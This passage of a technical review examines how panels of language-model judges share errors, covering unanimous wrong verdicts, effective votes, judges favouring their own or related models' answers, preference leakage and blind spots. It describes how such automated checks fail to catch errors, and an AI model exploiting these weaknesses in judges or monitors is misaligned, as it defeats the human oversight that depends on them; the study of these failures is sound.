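The majority vote of the "hard items" panel is the least accurate of the four, slightly worse than a single judge. But keeping only unanimous labels works fairly well on this panel, because judges who guess tend to split, and with ten judges almost no unanimous errors remain. The "shared source" panel has the most accurate majority vote of the three correlated panels, but also by far the most unanimous errors. Adding judges doesn't remove these errors, because each new judge repeats the same source.

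In that panel, adding judges makes a unanimous vote less trustworthy. Many judges answering independently rarely all agree, so as the panel grows, a larger share of the unanimous votes comes from the shared source. The share of unanimous labels that are wrong rises from 13.4% with five judges to 17.2% with ten, and it approaches the source's error rate of 20% as more judges are added. Sasahara and colleagues connect this kind of effect to earlier work on a "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement becomes less reassuring when a systematic failure is possible.

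Real panels probably have both problems. Liu describes a physics question about a particle accelerator. Four models from different developers set up the calculation the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions, but the recorded answer is 3,536. A shared assumption is the more likely explanation, because arithmetic slips would have produced four different numbers.

Kohli tried to separate the effect of difficulty by grouping sentence pairs according to how much 100 people had disagreed about them. If the judges had erred independently within each group, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, rather than the actual 72%. Differences in difficulty between the groups explained only about 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. This suggests that shared beliefs matter more than difficulty, but it isn't conclusive, because pairs that divide people aren't necessarily hard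 for models.

### What the model leaves out

The Beta model is crude, but it can fit real votes closely. Kohli's nine judges had a mean accuracy of 67.5%. Given that figure and the judges' average correlation, the formulas predict that all nine would be right on 288 of the 1,000 pairs and all nine wrong on 47. The actual counts were 290 and 51.

The model assumes that all judges are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that judges vote without discussion. In real panels, some judges are more accurate than others, and some pairs are much more alike than others. An average correlation can hide a group of nearly identical judges.

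The formula also uses the same s for every item. Some questions have one very tempting wrong answer and others have none, so using the average s understates the floor. Suppose erring judges always agree on half the items and never agree on the other half. The average s is then 0.5, and the formula gives 12 unanimously wrong items in the worked example, when the true number would be 196.

The model also counts accepting a wrong label and rejecting a correct one as the same kind of error. Both do harm, but only the first puts a wrong label into the dataset. Two panels with the same accuracy can therefore let through very different numbers of wrong labels if one accepts labels more readily. The number also depends on how many wrong labels the generator produced.

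A developer can't work out the inputs a, r and s from the votes, because that requires knowing which answers are right. Liu finds that a few hundred items with trusted labels are enough for a usable estimate, but the items have to come from the same subject area as the dataset.

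## How alike are the errors of today's models?

The formulas for a panel's hidden errors depend on how often models err on the same items and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Researchers have measured both. The average error correlation between models from different companies mostly falls between about 0.25 and 0.5. When two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they pick the same wrong option roughly two to three times as often as chance predicts.

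### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. Stanford's HELM leaderboard supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched, so that two good models wouldn't count as similar merely because both are usually right.

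A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option 33% of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

In the Beta model of the previous section, two judges that are both wrong agree with probability s², so 60% agreement corresponds to an s of about 0.77. When all five judges on a panel are wrong, they would then give the same wrong answer about 28% of the time, compared with 1.2% if each picked a wrong option at random. The true share is probably higher, because using an average s understates it.

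Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs match most. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company match 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture match 7.6 points more often. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, a shared company adds only 2.2 points and accuracy matters far more. The regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies. The rate rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds only five points. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

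This is a problem for developers, who naturally choose accurate models as judges. But some of the effect may come from how the team measured agreement. Accurate models miss mainly hard questions, which may more often have a wrong option that is nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Errors in the answer key could also produce the effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two strong models both answer all of these correctly. Their answers match, and both are marked wrong. They also both miss another 3% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, so their measured match rate is (2 + 1.5)/5, or 70%. Now suppose two weak models both answer only half of the miskeyed questions correctly, and both miss another 29% of questions, again matching on half. Their measured match rate is (1 + 14.5)/30, or 52%, even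 though the two pairs match equally often on real errors.

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models. Such unusually close agreement is hard to explain unless the models are related in some way that neither company has described, so using judges from two companies doesn't guarantee two separate models.

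### How many votes do nine judges carry?

Kim and colleagues' match rate covers only cases where both models erred, so it doesn't measure how often models err together. The nine judges on Kohli's panel came from seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek), but they carry only about 2.2 effective votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with the 94% expected of independent judges. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8% on its own, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

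The result also held on three other tests. The nine judges amounted to 2.35 effective votes on a second set of sentence pairs, 2.48 on a test where the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies.

Kohli also changed how the judges received the original task. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike:

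| Condition | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 0.394 | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.399 | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Higher temperature | 0.393 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.456 | 1.94 | 69.2% |

Kohli's explanation is that the models reason in similar ways, which amplifies the errors they share. Or reasoning may lead them all to read the sentences more strictly than most people do. The judges did lean toward "contradiction". Where all nine were wrong, 51% of the errors were false verdicts of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the pairs carry that label.

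These judges, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on the market in June 2026, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open ones. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the error correlation of every pair predicted only 2.3%, so measuring judges two at a time can understate how often a whole panel fails together.

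The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A program marked the answers, so the 5.2% contains no errors by judge models. But the best models now rarely fail on this test, so some of the 17 problems may have a faulty answer key, or an answer in a form that the program didn't recognise. The share of items that every model got wrong was 7.9% on programming tasks, where Chen ran the code to check it, and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions without answer options. Five judge models marked the science answers, so the 12.7% could include errors that the judges shared.

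### Does a judge from another company help?

In four comparisons, judges from the same company shared errors only slightly more than judges from different companies. If shared errors came mainly from a company's own methods, judges from different companies would be close to independent. For one of the comparisons, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) had 15 open models judge true and false claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". For this comparison, they took the verdicts from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its words.

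| Study | Task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, 15 models | Mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims, read by probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The three most correlated pairs on Kohli's panel all match models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). Kohli also tested a panel of only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families. It had 1.93 effective votes, which implies an average correlation of 0.44, higher than the full panel's. Kohli attributes this to the best judges erring on the same hard items.

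A lower correlation also does less good than one might hope. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors on those claims have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each judge accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them at r = 0.36 and 8.2% at r = 0.26. Mixing model families helped even less in Gorbett and colleagues' data. With one kind of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and much of that range comes from how many false claims each model accepts on its own. A developer therefore gains more from choosing a judge that accepts few false claims than from choosing one with a different maker.

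### Confident errors

A judge that works differently might make mistakes on different items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev and three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against rubrics, which are lists of criteria with a description of each level. People had already graded the same material.

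Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections. On these 84 items, 242 of the three language models' 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected figure under independence was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that same answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline therefore already allows for a general habit of grading harshly. The repeat rate changed little with more reasoning effort (97.2%) or more expensive models from the same companies (94.8%). The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier-like judge, against an expected 47.9%.

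These figures come from an extreme sample and overstate how often the judges share an ordinary error. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 percentage points on six collections and by 9 on the seventh. But a developer who uses confidence to choose which verdicts to recheck would skip the errors in the extreme sample. On every collection, the language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident.

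Agreement among repeated answers from a single model is also a weak sign of accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding then tested whether the most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the 50 answers agreed on it. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve conditions but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. For each model and prompt, it was higher on AIME, as one would expect, since wrong answers can vary far more there.

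The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Newer models score far higher on GPQA, so the 48% figure is out of date. But Ding found a similar pattern in three Claude models, the most consistent of which was not the most accurate.

Ding also compared models from different companies, on only 46 GPQA questions. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, or 71%. The rate expected by chance was 38%, allowing for each model's bias toward particular answer letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 also shared significantly more wrong answers with GPT-4.1 than expected by chance, but the excess for Claude Opus 4.7 could be luck.

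The position of the options explains part of this confidence. The GPT-4.1 models picked option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its text. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Two judges that avoid the same letter will share errors unrelated to the science.

### Why do models share errors?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and most of the evidence fits more than one of them.

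Models that learn from the same web pages should lack the same facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English. The models didn't know 67% to 93% of the facts, depending on the model and the language. When two models came from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one didn't know were unknown to both. Of the facts that at least one knew, both knew only 16% to 61%.

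Two models that both fail on most of the questions will inevitably fail on many of the same ones. The overlap in failures was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would give, while the overlap in known facts was 5 to 12 times chance. A gap in shared training text would produce this pattern, but Aijaz and colleagues did not see the training text. Such a gap would also explain only why models err on the same items, not why they choose the same wrong answer.

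Models could also share an error because many web pages repeat the same falsehood. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The models tended to prefer the correct answer, but showed no such preference when the incorrect solutions followed one coherent rule. This is the most direct evidence that consistent errors in shared text can survive training, because the researchers controlled the training text. The models were small, though, with at most 3 billion parameters. Today's models also go through further training, which removes some common misconceptions, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

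Errors could also pass from one model to another, since developers train models on text and labels that other models wrote. The Decider's training code, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, and one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors, GPT-5.6 Luna, belongs to the same model family as Sol. But Perplexity doesn't disclose how many such examples it used. The language models repeated Jev's confident errors more often than the Decider's, and Jev's training data are secret. Rao and Callison-Burch's results therefore can't show how much copied labels contribute to the shared errors.

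Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. If companies do this in similar ways, their models may become alike even if their base models differ. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares Llama 3.1-70B with Hermes 3.1, which has the same base weights but different post-training. Their preferences over 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at about 0.6 with those of DeepSeek, GLM and GPT, which share none of its weights. This suggests that post-training shapes preferences more than the base model does. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of models with the same base weights, and Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37% of the questions.

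Factual errors seem to depend more on the base model. Many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are versions of the same base model that different people have trained further, and Kim and colleagues found that models there with the same architecture share more wrong answers. Post-training may still make errors more uniform by narrowing the range of answers a model gives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, in three model families, the instruction-tuned version matched a requested distribution of answers less closely than the base version did. Such narrowing would make different companies' models share errors only if they narrowed towards the same answers, which this comparison doesn't test.

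Finally, judge models may apply a rubric too literally. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, human raters gave 36% of the grades at the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each gave at most 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the rubric doesn't state. If so, any judge that follows only the text would be too strict in the same way. Yet the Decider, given the same text, matched the human grades on ELLIPSE about as often as the raters matched one another (51.0% against 51.4%). It was trained on a large set of labelled tasks and may have learned such conventions from them.

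Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same rubric to untrained people to tell whether the rubric is faulty or the models share a habit. If the people grade as strictly as the models, the rubric is probably at fault. Kohli reworded the prompts and the judges' errors hardly changed, which is evidence against wording as the main cause on that task. However, a reworded prompt can still leave out the same conventions as the original.

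Some of the similarity appears to come from the models themselves rather than any particular task. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts. They measured how much structure two models' answers share by comparing how well the texts compress together and apart. Pairs with more shared structure also gave the same wrong answers more often on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The link is modest, with an average rank correlation of 0.22 in absolute value, but a badly worded rubric can't explain it. Tieman and Markou suspect that it comes from common training data, similar architectures and copying between models, but their data don't separate these causes.

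### Are the shared errors really errors?

The main objection to these studies is that the answer most people prefer may not be the only right one, since some items have more than one defensible reading. If nine models all adopt the less popular reading, Kohli's method records nine perfectly correlated errors, although no model has made a mistake.

Kohli's data allow a partial test of whether ambiguity causes the correlation. On 179 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, at least 80% of the people chose the same label, so the correlation should nearly disappear on these pairs if ambiguity caused it. The effective number of votes rose only from 2.18 to 2.67, which means that the average correlation fell from 0.39 to about 0.30. Ambiguity may therefore account for roughly a quarter of the correlation on this task.

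The unanimous verdicts also suggest that the judges' errors are not independent, since 9.1% of them were wrong by the human standard. Even if half of those were defensible readings, about 4.5% of all unanimous verdicts would still be wrong, compared with the 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

People also face the ambiguous items, but their errors are much less alike. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn from the 100 would have 5.8 effective votes on the same sentence pairs, which implies a correlation of 0.08. But this comparison favours people because the standard is the majority verdict of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them share would count as correct.

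Other studies use standards that don't depend on human opinion. The false claims in Gorbett and colleagues' data include simple comparisons of numbers, and on average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when answering in words. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were settled by later events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure isn't comparable with Kohli's 0.39, because even sensible forecasters working independently will all be wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on other questions.

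The objection is strongest for tasks that call for interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed where pupils went wrong in mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another more than two human raters did before the raters settled their differences. The models' majority vote matched the final human labels with a kappa of 0.57, slightly below the best single model's 0.60. The models shared a reading of the dialogues that differed from the human one, but the raters' disagreements suggest that some labels were debatable.

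The same doubt applies to much of the rubric study. Six of its seven graded collections had several raters per item, and 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors in those six were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters were unanimous on the other ten. Only 10 of the language models' 252 verdicts differed from Jev's, so at least 20 of their 30 verdicts on those ten items must have repeated its error. Disagreement among raters can't explain these repeated errors, but ten items are too few to give a reliable rate.

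Some of the human labels in that study depend on a rounding choice. On ELLIPSE, the average of the raters' grades fell exactly halfway between two levels for 47% of the labels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up. Measured against the resulting labels, the Decider graded almost half a level too low on average. If they had rounded down, its average error would have been close to zero.

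## What changes when the judge resembles the generator?

A judge is likely to approve a wrong label if it would have given the same wrong answer itself, so its similarity to the generator matters. The two are often closely related. In the telecom pipeline, four of the six models came from OpenAI. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, GPT-4o graded some of its own answers.

A related judge can favour the generator's work because both models make the same factual errors, or because the judge scores text in a familiar style higher. Rewording the text can remove the familiar style, but it doesn't correct the errors.

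### How a judge passes an error it shares

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. A judge with the same accuracy answers the same questions and accepts each label that matches its own answer.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 640 | 704 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 40 | 104 |
| Accepted labels that are wrong | 5.9% | 12.9% |

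The correlated judge accepts more than twice as many wrong labels. It also accepts more labels overall (808 against 680), which makes the generator look better.

Real judges behave somewhat as if they solve a problem before checking an answer, though they don't necessarily do so. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check one another's solutions. In a subset of 12 models, pairs whose solutions were more alike accepted more of each other's wrong solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

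Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of a check as the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the share that was right before the check. In the example above, this gain is 14.1 percentage points for the independent judge and 7.1 for the correlated one. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models gained least from checking themselves. This may be partly because some models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older model families.

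How well a judge can check an answer also depends on the subject. A judge can check a completed Sudoku against the rules even if it can't solve the puzzle, but checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Gains were therefore larger on logic and mathematics than on factual recall.

### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of how similarly two models answer, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

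$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement between the models. If each model's probabilities for the options are available, c_obs is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. If only their answers are available, c_obs is the share of questions on which the answers match.

The chance agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with n options and models with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

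$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{n-1}$$

The first term covers questions that both models get right. The second covers questions that both get wrong, assuming each picks among the wrong options at random. As with kappa, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Take ten questions with four options each, where the correct answer is always A:

| Question | 1–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
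|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A | A | B | B | B |
| Weaker relative of the judge | A | C | B | B | B |
| Weaker unrelated model | A | C | B | C | C |
| Stronger unrelated model | A | A | A | A | C |

The judge is 70% accurate and its relative 50%. Their chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.5)/3 = 0.40. They agree on eight of the ten questions, so their CAPA is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.67. The weaker unrelated model has the same accuracy as the relative but agrees with the judge on only six questions, so its CAPA with the judge is 0.33. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement. It is 0.6 for both pairs, so it doesn't show that the relative gives the same wrong answers as the judge.

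### When the judge's answers replace the key

The same ten questions show what happens to scores if a developer has no answer key and uses the judge's answers instead:

| | True score | Score by the judge's answers | CAPA with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker relative | 50% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Weaker unrelated model | 50% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Stronger unrelated model | 90% | 70% | 0.17 |

On question 8, the judge wrongly answers B. Its relative gains a point by making the same error, while the stronger model loses a point for answering correctly. A model's score equals its true accuracy, plus the share of questions on which it repeats the judge's errors, minus the share that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. A perfect model would score only 70% here, which is the judge's accuracy, while the judge would score 100%.

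Kim and colleagues tested this on the HELM leaderboard, using the most accurate model from each company as the judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated the more accurate ones. Familiar style can't explain this, because the experiment compared only the options the models chose, and the judge never read the other models' text.

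The result means that an established judge will mark more correct answers wrong as the newer models it evaluates get better. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against trusted labels separately for every model it scores.

### When the judge reads the answers

Goel and colleagues chose 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their answer options. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once with the options and once in free text. They used the answers with options to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

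The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity, measured by CAPA. This figure overstates the effect of similarity, because accurate models should score higher and also tend to resemble a capable judge. With the scored model's accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. It was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B and highest for three judges with between 8 and 27 billion parameters.

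In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. With options, the small Qwen model got 41% of the questions right and the Llama model 51%. A developer who relied on this judge would have picked the worse model. (The multiple-choice accuracies are only a stand-in for accuracy on the free-text answers.)

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. But much of it could arise without favouritism. If a judge only compared each answer with its own, scores among equally accurate models would rise linearly with CAPA. The observed correlation is weaker, which suggests that judges do more than match answers, although CAPA may not carry over between questions with answer options and questions without them. The study also doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher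 scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

### Self-preference

The judge resembles the generator most when they are the same model, and researchers have studied this case the most. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It isn't always a mistake, since a strong model's answer is often the better one.

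In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two was right, its choice was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it did so 73% of the time. More accurate models tended to make fewer errors but to prefer a larger share of their wrong answers over correct ones.

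A judge that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise the right solution, whichever model wrote the wrong one, so choosing its own wrong answer doesn't necessarily show self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measuring how much less often the judge chose it. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% probability of being better than the alternative, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two were almost equal. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

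Roytburg and colleagues attribute the other 89.6% mainly to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions, but shared errors would produce the same result. If the other model gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the judge would favour that answer too, and the control would subtract the effect. The test therefore measures only the added effect of the judge having written the answer itself. The rest still matters to a developer, because a wrong label does the same damage whether the judge recognises the answer as its own or merely agrees with it.

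In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured self-preference on criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a given test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

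On simple instructions, the ratios for 12 judges ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, and the ratio was high partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. Its own failures might also be unusually hard to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the items by how often the 12 judges had misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio still ranged from 7 to 15 in the three groups that contained its failures, but gpt-oss-120B's fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group.

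General difficulty therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's result, but a shared error still might. A model that misreads a task when writing code may misread it the same way when judging the code. Objective criteria don't prevent this, because the judge still has to work out whether the answer meets them.

On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five judges did, after allowing for its general strictness. Both Llama 4 judges showed the opposite bias and were less lenient towards their own answers than towards those of unrelated models.

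### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the output of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 30,000 prompts to each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) and trained separate copies of a smaller model on each one's answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other on open-ended questions.

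Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each student won 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other's did, the score would be (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the actual score was 23.6%. It depended strongly on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

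| Relationship between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero for both kinds of student. These tests also have no correct answers, so the scores show that the judges have different preferences, but not which judge is wrong.

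Style accounts for a good part of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The judges apparently didn't need to know which student wrote an answer, since they identified their own students no better than chance. The answers did carry traces of each teacher, because a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming.

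### Telling familiar style from a shared error

A judge's own answer usually differs from a rival's in both style and content, and either could explain why the judge prefers its own. To separate the two causes, a study must change one and keep the other fixed. Mahbub and Feng (2025) did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each answer gave an option and a short reason for it, and the judge had to choose between its own wrong answer and a rival's correct one.

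Replacing two words of a judge's own reason with synonyms made the judge choose the correct answer more often. Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 percentage points for four additional judges, including Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small. Mistral-Small's accuracy on these cases rose from 27% to 34%, so it still chose its own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered texts, so the results suggest that familiar wording influences judges, but only to a limited extent.

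The judge then paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in its own style. Self-preference grew, because the answers now differed only in content and the judge chose the one it agreed with. If style were the main cause, self-preference should have shrunk further.

Mahbub and Feng also swapped the reasons, pairing the judge's wrong option with the rival's reason and the rival's correct option with a reason by the judge. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, while the two weaker ones moved away from it. This may mean strong judges favour their own style even over their own answer, but strong models may also write more convincing reasons.

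Roytburg and colleagues ran a cleaner test of style. In one version of their control, they kept only the other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's, so only the reasoning and wording differed. Three of the 11 judges, all among the larger ones (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B), still favoured their own text by 8 to 13 percentage points. The other eight showed either no preference or a slight preference for the other model's text.

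Studies that use other models to decide which answers are correct are less suited to finding errors that models share. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for instance, measures self-preference against the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that response style and post-training data both affect self-preference. But if the judge shares a false belief with those three models, this method won't count it as bias.

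A developer with a set of labels known to be wrong can run a similar test on any judge. The judge first answers each question without seeing the label, and later decides whether to accept the label. In this constructed example, the judge has no preference for style at all:

| Source of the wrong labels | Labels that match the judge's own answer | Accepted if they match | Accepted if they differ | Accepted overall |
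|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related generator | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| Unrelated generator | 30% | 90% | 30% | 48% |

The judge's acceptance rate for wrong labels is 18 percentage points higher when they come from the related generator, entirely because the two models share more errors. When a label matches the judge's own answer, the judge is equally likely to accept it from either generator, and the same holds when the label doesn't match. If the judge preferred the related generator's style, the rows would differ in the third or fourth column.

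When a label comes with an explanation, the test can't separate familiar wording from familiar reasoning. But many labels are only a class, a number or an option letter, so a judge has almost no style to recognise. Hiding the generator's name or paraphrasing its text won't help with those labels, because the judge would still give the same wrong answer.

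## What happens when no judge knows the subject?

A judge without a reference answer can check a label only if it can answer the question itself or at least knows enough to rule the label out. If it can do neither, it has a blind spot, a kind of error it can't detect because it lacks the knowledge or has learned the same false claim as the model that wrote the label. It will usually still return a verdict, based on how fluent and plausible the label sounds and whether it has the expected format. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge may also reject a valid answer that it doesn't know.

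If none of the judges knows the relevant fact, they can all approve a well-written false label, and the developer sees no disagreement that might signal the error.

### Why extra judges don't help

Suppose each judge accepts a share t of the true labels and a share f of the false ones, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. A developer keeps the labels that all M judges accept. Then

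$$\left(\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}}\right)_{\text{after}} = \left(\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}}\right)_{\text{before}} \times \left(\frac{f}{t}\right)^M$$
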